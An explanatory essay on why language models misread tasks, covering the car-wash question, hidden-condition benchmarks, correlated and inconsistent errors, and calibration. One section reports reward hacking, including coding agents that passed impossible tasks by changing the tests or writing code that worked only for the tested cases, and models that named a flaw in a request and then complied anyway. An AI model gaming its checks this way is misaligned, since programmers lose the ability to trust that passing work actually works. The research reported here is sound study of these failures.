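On 15 February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post received 1,499 points and 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

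The chatbots' reasons would have made sense for someone going to buy a coffee. Fifty metres takes less than a minute on foot, starting the engine for such a short trip wastes fuel, and walking is better for the environment. In the text that models learn from, advice about trips that short presumably nearly always favours walking, and in this question only the purpose of the trip was a reason to drive.

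In about 70 per cent of the failures that Jo collected, the model treated the question as only about distance. In about another 10 per cent, it mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One answer told the owner that they could drive through the wash bay when they arrived.

Jo connects the question to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about actions has to work out which facts each action leaves unchanged. Walking to the car wash moves the owner but leaves the car at home. The question omits this because a human listener would hardly need to be told.

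In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through Opper, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On the first attempt, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times.

| Right answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
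| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The models chose "drive" in 106 of the 530 repeated runs, or 20 per cent. The five reliable models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but also Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model that did better than the larger, newer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the right answers were no more reassuring than the wrong ones. On its first attempt, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten repeats, it made the same argument but concluded "walk".

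### How people answer it

A common reply was that people would fail too, so Wunderlich had Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgements from large groups, ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two choices. Of these, 71.5 per cent chose "drive". The other 28.5 per cent chose "walk", which therefore seems to be a human-like error.

However, people who answer a stray question on a screen may not read it. The result would be the same if 57 per cent pressed a button at random and the rest read the question and chose "drive". Others may have thought they were being asked whether such a short drive is worth the trouble.

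More attentive people do much better on similar questions. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked trained raters about everyday choices that depend on an unstated condition, and in 96.5 per cent of the ratings they chose the action the condition required. That figure is too high for people in general, because the researchers kept only scenarios that most raters agreed on. Still, it suggests that inattention explains a good part of the 28.5 per cent.

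A person who set off on foot would be making a slip of habit, like Norman's on the way to the fish store, and would notice by the time they arrived. A chatbot never makes the trip, so it depends on the user to object. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of the cases where it had been given only the bare question, but that follow-up nearly gives away the answer.

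IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes how people reacted on social media. Sceptics took the answers as proof that AI isn't intelligent, while defenders blamed the question for leaving out information. Marina Danilevsky, an IBM researcher, thinks such questions test whether a model can tell what a user means. She says users would find a model unbearable if it asked what they meant every time, but they also get angry when it jumps to conclusions.

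The defenders have a point about the missing information, but anyone giving an instruction has to leave out nearly everything. The sceptics' conclusion depends on why the models answered "walk", and later experiments examined that question.

### Whether the models lacked the knowledge

The answer "walk" may not come from a lack of knowledge about what a car wash is for. Jo ran several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. The bare question never produced the answer "drive". When Jo added a description of the user, including the make of her car and the fact that it was parked in the driveway, the model answered "drive" 6 times. When Jo instead told the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, with no new facts about the car, it answered "drive" 17 times.

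The model's answer seems to have depended on how it described the task. In all 17 successes, it had written mainly about getting the car to the car wash, while in the 3 failures it had written about getting the person there. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so once it has written that the car must go to the car wash, it is likely to answer "drive".

If so, it should also matter whether the model writes its reasoning before its answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right in all 100 runs with the same four steps. Jo then put those steps inside a commercial interview coach's prompt of more than 60 lines. The model got the question right in none of 20 runs with one user's profile and in 6 of 20 with another's. The longer prompt told the model to lead with specifics, and Jo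 thinks this made it commit to an answer before it had reasoned. In one run, it first recommended walking and then correctly explained why the car had to be there. The two prompts differed in many other ways, so the order is a plausible but unproven cause.

Li and colleagues measured how the distance and the purpose of the trip combine. They took seven open models, placed the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and calculated for each distance *d*

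s(d) = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the right answer really does depend on distance.

If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, *s* for the car wash would be negative at every distance, and the curve would be flat. In fact, it had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve in all seven models, but was lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

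s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ.

The purpose of the trip worked like a fixed penalty on walking, between 2.0 and 10.1 units depending on the model. In six of the models, the preference for short walks outweighed this penalty until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but the penalty worked in the same way. The model only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (*s* = 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1), so a penalty of 2.5 brought it to about −1.6, or odds of 5 to 1 for driving. In Wunderlich's test, the same model had said "drive" only once in ten runs, so its answer may depend a lot on how the tester asks.

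### Conditions that apply and conditions that don't

A model that answers "drive" may have taken the car into account, or it may just tend to say "drive". To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which changing a word or two removes the hidden condition. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry is replaced with a lamp, which reverses the right answer.

Let *p*_A be how often a model chooses the action that the condition requires when the condition applies, and *p*_R how often it chooses the same action when the condition has been removed. The difference, *S* = *p*_A − *p*_R, is 1 for a model that always gets both versions right and 0 for a model whose answers don't depend on the condition. A model that always answers "drive" therefore gets an *S* of 0, even though it always gets the car wash question right.

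| | *p*_A | *p*_R | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

All ten models in the study acted on a condition that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that was present, but it acted on an absent one 18 per cent of the time. A similar mistake would be telling someone to drive to the car wash when they only want to buy a gift card there.

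Questions like the original one, where something had to be at the destination, remained the hardest. Models chose the right action on these 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 92 per cent or more for other kinds of hidden condition. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

So the strange answer about the car wash is some evidence about a model's other answers, but weaker evidence than the sceptics thought. It gives us reason to expect trouble with tyres and petrol, but much less reason to expect it with a pharmacy that can't fill a prescription. A user could learn to check whether the advice would have them leave behind something they need to bring. These errors are much less random than Schneier and Sanders described.

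These pairs also cast doubt on simple fixes. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that told the model to list the conditions for success before answering. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly raised *S*, and only by 0.04. A prompt that makes a model more cautious on every question will seem to work if the tester asks only questions that call for caution. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about four standard prompting methods. Jo tested only the version in which the car has to be there, so we don't know whether the four steps would also have led the model to tell someone buying a gift card to drive.

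### The viral question after the publicity

In May 2026, some models still failed a version of the original question, although Danilevsky says the original no longer fools models because discussion of it has reached their training data. The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, put this version to models through ordinary chat apps, usually once for each setting. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all answered "walk" in identical words. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 answered "drive". Three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, answered correctly when the amount of reasoning was left on automatic.

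A model that has read about the car wash question may answer it correctly and still fail the tyre question, so the newly written pairs are better evidence. Li and colleagues tested models as they stood in July 2026. Neither test included later models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

### SaliTrap

Wunderlich and Jo used a single question, whereas *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a test made up of 1,145 requests that cannot succeed.

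| Why the request cannot succeed | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool lacks a property it needs | 195 | carrying sand in an open funnel |
| The surroundings stop the tool from working | 164 | navigating by compass in a very strong magnetic field |
| Time or the human body rules it out | 301 | studying now to raise the mark of a past exam |
| A rule or institution won't accept it | 485 | paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens |

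The items hide the problem among an average of six numbers. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel, carrying up to 8 kilograms a trip at 8 yuan each, and the user asks for the number of trips and the total cost. A model can answer 38 trips and 304 yuan, which is correct arithmetic, but the plan won't work because the sand runs out through the bottom of the funnel.

A model passed an item if it pointed out the problem and declined to produce the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8 per cent of items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 per cent, and eight of the twelve models passed fewer than 30 per cent. Models did worse on items with more numbers.

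Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They tried candidate items on strong models and kept the ones that caused failures. If a model detected the trap too easily, another model rewrote the item to hide it better. A model that failed on one trap in fifty would still score terribly on a test made up of the traps it had failed on. The two highest-scoring models were among the four that the researchers used to select items, so the test may be harder on them than on the rest.

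SaliTrap did not test people, so it can't show whether only machines fail in this way. Many people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong by doing the obvious sum, and some might start dividing 300 by 8 too.

In many failures, the model mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44 per cent of all items. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2 per cent of the time after recognising the trap, but their calculation excludes the cases in which it recognised the trap and declined. Including those cases lowers the rate to a little under 60 per cent.

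To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers retested four of them on these cases. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the impossible thing was possible. The models now answered correctly in 90 to 97 per cent of cases. They had already mentioned the problem in these cases the first time, which makes the result less surprising. It also doesn't show what they knew in the cases where they never mentioned the problem.

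A different experiment gives better evidence on those cases. Wu and colleagues told two models to check first whether a task's basic conditions held, without saying what was wrong. GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5. The instruction contained no facts about funnels or tokens, so on many items the models must have had the knowledge but not used it. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would make a model refuse a good plan. Li and colleagues' pairs suggest this is a real risk.

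### Scoring well without doing the job

A model that recommends walking gains nothing by it. In specification gaming, by contrast, the unwanted behaviour is what earns the score.

The best-known example is from 2016, when OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a computer game in which boats race round a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the way rather than for finishing. The researchers rewarded the program for points and expected it to learn to race. Instead, it found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and went round in circles knocking them down. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 per cent higher on average than human players. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the episode in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*.

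Nothing in the program's training represented the point of the race, so the program hadn't overlooked it. Most ways of steering that hit more targets also take the boat further round the course. But training tries a huge number of ways of steering and strengthens whichever score best, including any that hit many targets without making progress. A designer who thinks only of normal play won't notice that these exist. Researchers also call this kind of error reward hacking when it happens in training by reward.

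The two kinds of failure may therefore change differently as systems improve. A more capable system should overlook fewer unstated conditions, but it may also be better at finding ways to score that its designers never thought of.

### Coding agents and their tests

Programmers now have AI agents write whole pieces of software, and usually check the result with automated tests because nobody has time to read all the code. The tests are meant to show that the program works, but they cover only some of what users will do with it.

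*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between following an instruction and serving its purpose. It gives an agent a description of a program and a set of visible tests, each of which tries one feature on its own. A second, hidden set uses the same features in combination, as a real user would. *SpecBench* takes the difference between the pass rates on the two sets as a measure of reward hacking.

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code, which works out to about 8 points for each doubling.

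Some of this gap may come from ordinary mistakes. A conscientious programmer can also write features that work separately but fail together, especially in a long program. In this test, the smaller, less capable models had larger gaps, which looks more like lack of skill than deliberate gaming.

A test that nobody can pass honestly avoids this ambiguity. Suppose an agent is told to round prices down, but the test accepts only prices rounded up. An agent that follows the instructions will fail, so one that passes has put the test before the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) turned existing coding tasks into similar impossible ones. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that leading models often passed them, for example by changing the tests or writing code that worked only for the cases tested.

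Such failures are harder to catch than the advice to walk to the car wash. Anyone who thinks about that advice can see what is wrong with it, but the agent's code passes all its tests, so the programmer has no particular reason to look further and may learn of the fault only from a customer. If people judge the car wash advice more harshly because it looks more stupid, they may be worrying about the less dangerous failure.

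### People who follow the letter

People also follow instructions in ways that defeat their purpose, often deliberately. In a *work-to-rule*, employees put pressure on their employer by doing exactly what their contracts and the safety rules require and nothing else. Work slows down badly because it normally depends on people using their own judgement about the rules. A teacher who *teaches to the test* drills pupils in the questions examiners usually set, so their marks rise more than their understanding. Buckner's *Fallout 4* players do much the same for fun with their copper statues.

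A teacher who drills pupils for an exam is probably the closest human parallel to the coding agent. A head teacher who looks only at marks can't tell drilling from good teaching, just as a programmer who looks only at the visible tests can't tell software written to pass them from software that works. An unfamiliar exam would reveal the difference, and *SpecBench* uses hidden tests for the same reason.

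Psychologists have studied how people weigh the wording of a rule against its purpose. In one experiment described in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), an apartment owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Participants judge whether various visitors have broken the rule.

| | Floor stays clean | Floor gets dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor wears shoes | brand-new shoes | dirty boots |
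| Visitor is barefoot | clean feet | very dirty feet |

The visitor in new shoes breaks the wording of the rule without harming its purpose, while the one with dirty feet follows the wording but defeats the purpose. In experiments, people take both into account when they decide who has broken the rule. Earlier researchers gave some of these experiments to LLMs and found that the models' judgements correlated very highly with people's.

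So language models don't closely fit the popular picture of a machine that takes every word literally, at least when they judge other people's conduct. Another study suggests that they may err in the opposite direction. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged whether answers complied with 56 rules, and most leaned towards broad readings, though this varied from rule to rule. Broad readings aren't literal-minded, but they don't always serve a rule's purpose.

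The shoe question is easier than the car wash question because the researchers state the rule's purpose and ask directly whether a visitor has broken the rule. In the car wash question, the user states a goal but asks about something else, so the model has to connect the two itself. A model could therefore be good at recognising a rule's purpose and still overlook a purpose in the middle of a task.

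### Ignorance, motive and fear of blame

When an employee follows an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose, a manager will wonder whether the employee didn't understand the purpose, had some other aim, or was afraid to depart from the instruction. Explaining the purpose helps only an employee who didn't understand it. An employee with another aim needs a different incentive, and one who is afraid needs permission to object.

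Missing information is a good explanation for the boat going round in circles, since the score was the only information the program had about races. It explains language models' errors less well, because Jo's four steps and the instruction to check a task's conditions both improved answers without supplying the missing fact.

Employees who work to rule usually want something, such as better pay, and will stop when they get it. No comparable motive explains the answer "walk". Coding agents are a harder case, because training that rewards passing tests can leave them with a tendency to pass tests by whatever means work, which looks like a motive from outside. A manager can predict this behavior without deciding whether the agent has a motive, and can look for places where it could pass the tests without doing the work, as a school inspector might with a teacher whose pay depends on marks.

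The most interesting human comparison for SaliTrap is fear of blame. A clerk who notices that a form makes no sense may add a note saying so and process it anyway, because nobody gets into trouble for processing a form. GLM-5.1 often did something similar by raising an objection and then giving a complete plan. Wu and colleagues call this "sycophantic compliance", which suggests an eagerness to please, but their data show only that the plan followed the objection. A model has no job to lose, but training could have a similar effect if the people or programs grading its answers marked it down for questioning requests, much as Kalai and colleagues argue that grading encourages models to guess.

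OpenAI now includes the distinction between an instruction and its purpose in its *Model Spec*, the public document on how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the document's foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value. On this view, an instruction is very good evidence of what someone wants, but other evidence can outweigh it. This is the company's view of what its users want, not a survey result, but it agrees with the experiments on rules, in which people gave weight to both wording and purpose.

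A model that looks beyond the instruction can also guess wrong. The models in Li and colleagues' study did so whenever they acted on a condition that wasn't there, and a user who gets an answer to a question they didn't ask has reason to complain too. Asking the user what they meant would often prevent this, but, as Danilevsky says, people soon tire of being asked. Asking is probably worthwhile when a wrong guess would have serious consequences or be hard to notice. For example, a coding agent can save a lot of trouble by stopping to report that the programmer's instructions contradict the tests.

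## Whether equal error rates mean equal harm

Suppose a clerk and a program each get one form in ten wrong, and every wrong form that leaves the office costs the same to correct. They may still do unequal harm, because the office may catch more errors from one than from the other before the forms go out. How many it catches depends on whether a second reviewer would make the same error, whether the clerk or program would repeat it on another try, and whether the original answer came with any sign of uncertainty.

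### Three reviewers

Three reviewers each approve or reject the same 1,000 applications, and the majority decides. Each reviewer is wrong on 100 of them. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong about the same application is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the majority gets about 28 applications wrong. If all three are wrong about the same 100 applications, the majority gets 100 wrong, as many as a single reviewer would.

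| How the reviewers err | Wrong decisions | Applications on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 28 | 270 |
| All three share half of their errors | 58 | 142 |
| Always together | 100 | 0 |

The office can use the disagreements to decide which applications to check. If it sends all 270 to a manager who decides every case correctly, the only remaining error is the one application that all three reviewers got wrong. If the reviewers always make the same errors, they never disagree, so the manager gets no applications to check and all 100 errors remain.

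When there is no vote or check to catch errors, shared errors do no more harm on average than independent ones, unless harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures. Suppose each of 1,000 clinics has a 1 per cent chance of working with a serious fault in any year. If the faults are independent, about 10 clinics have one each year. If all the clinics run the same program, all 1,000 have the fault in one year out of 100 and none has it in the other 99. The average is 10 a year either way. The shared fault is worse only if 1,000 simultaneous failures do more than 100 times the harm of 10, which they may well do because patients would have no other clinic to go to.

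### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in three sets of data. Two came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042. For the third set, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. They rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs themselves for comparison.

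For every pair of models, they took the exam questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On the Helm questions, the models matched 60 per cent of the time. Each of these questions has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

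Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. On Helm, a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher agreed with other models about 5 percentage points more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

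Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because exam writers make some wrong options tempting. Two students who both miss a question would probably also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time, though the study didn't test students. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain why agreement rises with accuracy, since the best models would agree on the right answer to those questions and both be marked wrong.

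Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. To account for tempting options, they used the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each option was. On their scale of agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible. They also measured how differently two models write by checking how much a compression program could shorten one model's text with the help of the other's.

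The pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for shared failures, and the fifth of pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models therefore roughly halved the excess in shared failures. Part of what remains may be due to some questions being hard for everyone. The correction does not account for such questions, which would also give two people a score above 0.

Shared errors do the most damage when one model checks another. Companies often use a language model to grade other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. If the grader would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from its own company. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked down their correct answers to questions it got wrong.

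The effect is harder to judge in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those people presumably did not suit the job and would have been rejected by twenty competent recruiters too. The paper also cites a theoretical argument that applicants may gain on average when firms share a model, because about as many people get hired and those whom the model favours can choose among several offers.

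### Whether people's errors are more independent

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the model's probability. The average correlation between different models' errors was 0.77. Spiro quotes a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

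The range for people comes from a 2014 paper on human crowds. Spiro did not measure the correlation between individual people on the Metaculus questions, and this way of measuring errors produces high correlations even between unrelated forecasts. Suppose two forecasters independently pick numbers at random between 30 and 70 per cent, and half of the events happen. Both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.95.

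Human experts' errors can also have correlations far higher than 0.1 to 0.3. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied professional economists' forecasts from an American survey between 1968 and 2023. The average correlation between two economists' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting. Economists read the same statistics, and an unexpected recession makes them all wrong in the same direction.

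Diebold and colleagues also derive how much averaging helps. If *k* forecasters are unbiased and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the mean squared error of their average forecast, as a share of a single forecaster's, is

[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*.

Dividing 1 by this share gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of three forecasters | Worth of any number, at most |
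|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (within the range Spiro quotes for people) | 2.14 | 5.00 |
| 0.58 (economists, inflation next quarter) | 1.39 | 1.72 |
| 0.77 (Spiro's three models) | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| 0.80 (economists, growth next quarter) | 1.15 | 1.25 |

By this measure, asking three models instead of one gains very little, and the same is true of asking three economists about growth. The two groups answered different kinds of question, so we can't use the table to judge which group's members are more alike in general, but it does show that 0.1 to 0.3 isn't a safe assumption about people. The comparison of image classifiers with people is better evidence because both saw the same pictures, and the networks agreed with one another more than people did.

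Different language models also don't make exactly the same errors. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast events on another forecasting site. A simple statistical model used 160 older questions to learn how much weight to give each language model. On 94 newer questions, settled after all the models' training had ended, the weighted combination beat every individual model. Douven attributes this to differences between the models' errors. But such a combination can also gain by correcting an error that the models share, and all three of Spiro's models overestimated how often events would happen. Douven's models were still substantially less accurate than the site's human traders.

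If it is valuable for reviewers to make different errors, the best second reviewer may not be the most accurate one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who repeats their errors. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy in a pool of leading models, but it was the hardest member of the best combination to replace because its forecasts were the least like the rest.

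By the same reasoning, the strangeness of machine errors is an advantage when a person and a machine work together. A doctor and a program that misread different scans can expose each other's errors, as sources A and B did in the 100-item test. But the hospital still needs someone to settle the disagreements, and that person has to avoid overruling the program just because its answer looks silly.

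How far this holds probably depends on the task. Spiro compared the models' errors by topic with those the Metaculus community made before ChatGPT appeared. On technology questions, the models' forecasts were too high by 24.9 percentage points on average and the community's by 25.0. The pattern was similar across all five topics (*r* = 0.87), though five topics is a very small sample, and a surprising run of outcomes would again have pushed both groups' errors in the same direction. If models have learned people's misjudgements about technology, a person is a poor check on a model's technology forecasts, even if the model's errors on other tasks look odd.

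### Correcting a shared error

A shared error is easier to fix once someone has found it. Suppose 1,000 offices use a program with a fault that causes one error a day in each office, and one error in 10,000 leads to a complaint that somebody investigates. The first complaint arrives after about 10 days. By then the program has made about 10,000 errors, but one update fixes the fault in every office.

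Now suppose that 1,000 clerks each have a misunderstanding of their own and make one error a day. Complaints arrive just as often, but each one corrects only one clerk. After a year, complaints have corrected about 36 clerks, and the rest still make over 960 errors a day in total. So shared errors can do much less total harm than independent ones that start at the same rate, provided that the supplier listens to complaints and can repair the fault.

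Neither condition is certain to hold for language models. When several companies' models share an error, each company has to find and correct it separately. Retraining can also fix the reported example without fixing the underlying fault, as may have happened with the car wash question. And if the first error is a disaster, preventing a repeat does not undo the harm.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

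Suppose two kitchen scales each weigh a 10-kilogram sack many times. The first always shows 12 kilograms. The second shows 8 kilograms half the time and 12 the other half. Every reading on both scales is off by 2 kilograms, so both have a mean squared error of 4. But the first scale's readings are always too high, while the second's average out to the correct weight.

Statisticians express this difference by splitting the error in two:

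mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average reading and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance between each reading and that average. The first scale has a bias of 2 and no variance, while the second has no bias and a variance of 4.

Averaging removes variance but not bias. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* gives an example in which three people's estimates are wrong by 12, −14 and 3. Their mean squared error is about 116, but the errors nearly cancel, so the squared error of the average estimate is only 0.11. If all three estimates had been 12 too high, averaging would not have reduced the error.

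*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's total error over a set of questions that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of whether advanced AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question. Their formula for multiple-choice questions uses probabilities instead of distances, but picking the same wrong option every time still counts as bias, and switching between options counts as variance.

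Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, fixing software bugs, and questions about how an AI should behave. On all of these tasks, the models' errors were more inconsistent when the questions took them longer to reason about. Since harder questions usually take longer, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more inconsistent.

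By contrast, giving a model a larger allowance for reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is having trouble with the task rather than the cause of its inconsistency, though the study didn't establish the mechanism.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors of every kind. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, inconsistency made up the same share of the error or a larger one, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so their remaining error was more inconsistent.

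Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the total variance falls. In an invented example, a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger model has 10 and 20. Error-incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent, but the larger model has half the variance and less than a third of the total error. It is the better choice unless steady errors are much easier to guard against in the job at hand. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, but Rabanser and colleagues' tests of newer ones also found low consistency.

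### Repeated attempts

Inconsistent errors can do more or less harm than steady ones, depending on when someone looks for them. Suppose program P always gets the same 100 of 1,000 forms wrong and the rest right, while program Q has a one-in-ten chance of getting any form wrong on each run. Both have an error rate of 10 per cent. If the office runs each program three times and takes the majority answer, P still gets 100 forms wrong, but Q gets about 28 wrong, as with the three independent reviewers.

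Hägele and colleagues tried something similar with o4-mini on the science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As expected from the theory, variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same.

However, Q is harder to test before the office starts using it. A single trial reveals every form that P will get wrong, but a customer who sees Q succeed on a form learns little about what it will do with the same form tomorrow. Any given form has a 59 per cent chance of passing five trials in a row with Q and can still fail on the sixth.

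Repetition also helps little once an agent has sent a payment or deleted a file. Hägele and colleagues point out that one usually can't reset the world and try again. An agent could compare several plans before it acts, but over a long task each action changes the situation for the next, and small variations can add up.

We can't tell from this whether machines are less consistent than people. A researcher can start a model from the same state 30 times, but a person remembers answering a question, and may repeat the answer to seem consistent or change it because being asked again suggests that it was wrong. The only evidence about people in *The Hot Mess of AI* is a survey in which one group ranked AI models, people, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by how coherently they behave. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the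 survey collected opinions about behaviour and did not measure it.

A person's answers to the same question can vary. According to *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2016), averaging two guesses from the same person improves accuracy, though less than averaging guesses from different people. It would not help if each person made exactly the same error both times. But making a second guess is not the same as answering afresh, so this result can't give us a human figure for error-incoherence.

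For a customer, the differences between clerks may be the best human comparison for the differences between a model's runs. Someone who phones a tax office twice will probably speak to two people, who may give different advice. Researchers could give one case to 30 clerks and compare the spread of their answers with the spread of a model's answers over 30 runs. This wouldn't measure how consistent any one clerk is, but it would show whether callers would get more uniform advice from the model.

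### Confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. Suppose two systems each give an office 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the office has time to check 150. The first system marks 150 answers as doubtful, including 80 of the wrong ones, so checking those leaves 20 errors. The second expresses the same confidence in every answer, so the office has to pick 150 at random, which catches about 15 errors and leaves about 85. If each remaining error is equally harmful, the second system does more than four times as much harm despite having the same error rate.

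Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't solve the office's problem. The second system could report 90 per cent confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, since 90 per cent of its answers are right. To be useful, it must also report lower confidence in the answers that turn out wrong.

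Spiro's three models were not well calibrated. Events to which they gave probabilities near the middle of the scale usually happened less often than estimated. The models' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 8 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 15 for Gemini. The Metaculus community's probabilities matched the actual frequencies closely.

The community also did better on the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The community scored 0.084 and the models between 0.161 and 0.183. Spiro then removed 154 events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training, and their scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248, hardly better than always saying 50 per cent. But this second comparison is too hard on the models, because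 Spiro identified those events by looking for ones on which all three models were very confident and right. This method also removed any events that the models had forecast well without having seen the outcome.

Even the first comparison doesn't show how a model compares with a single colleague, because the community forecast combines the forecasts of at least 20 people, many of them experienced. This cancels some individual overconfidence. Individuals can judge themselves poorly, as the drivers in Shariff and colleagues' study did. The three models are also old. More recent evidence is mixed. Some reasoning models declined to answer more often on questions they had got wrong, but GPT-6 Luna stayed very confident when it picked wrong answers to legal questions.

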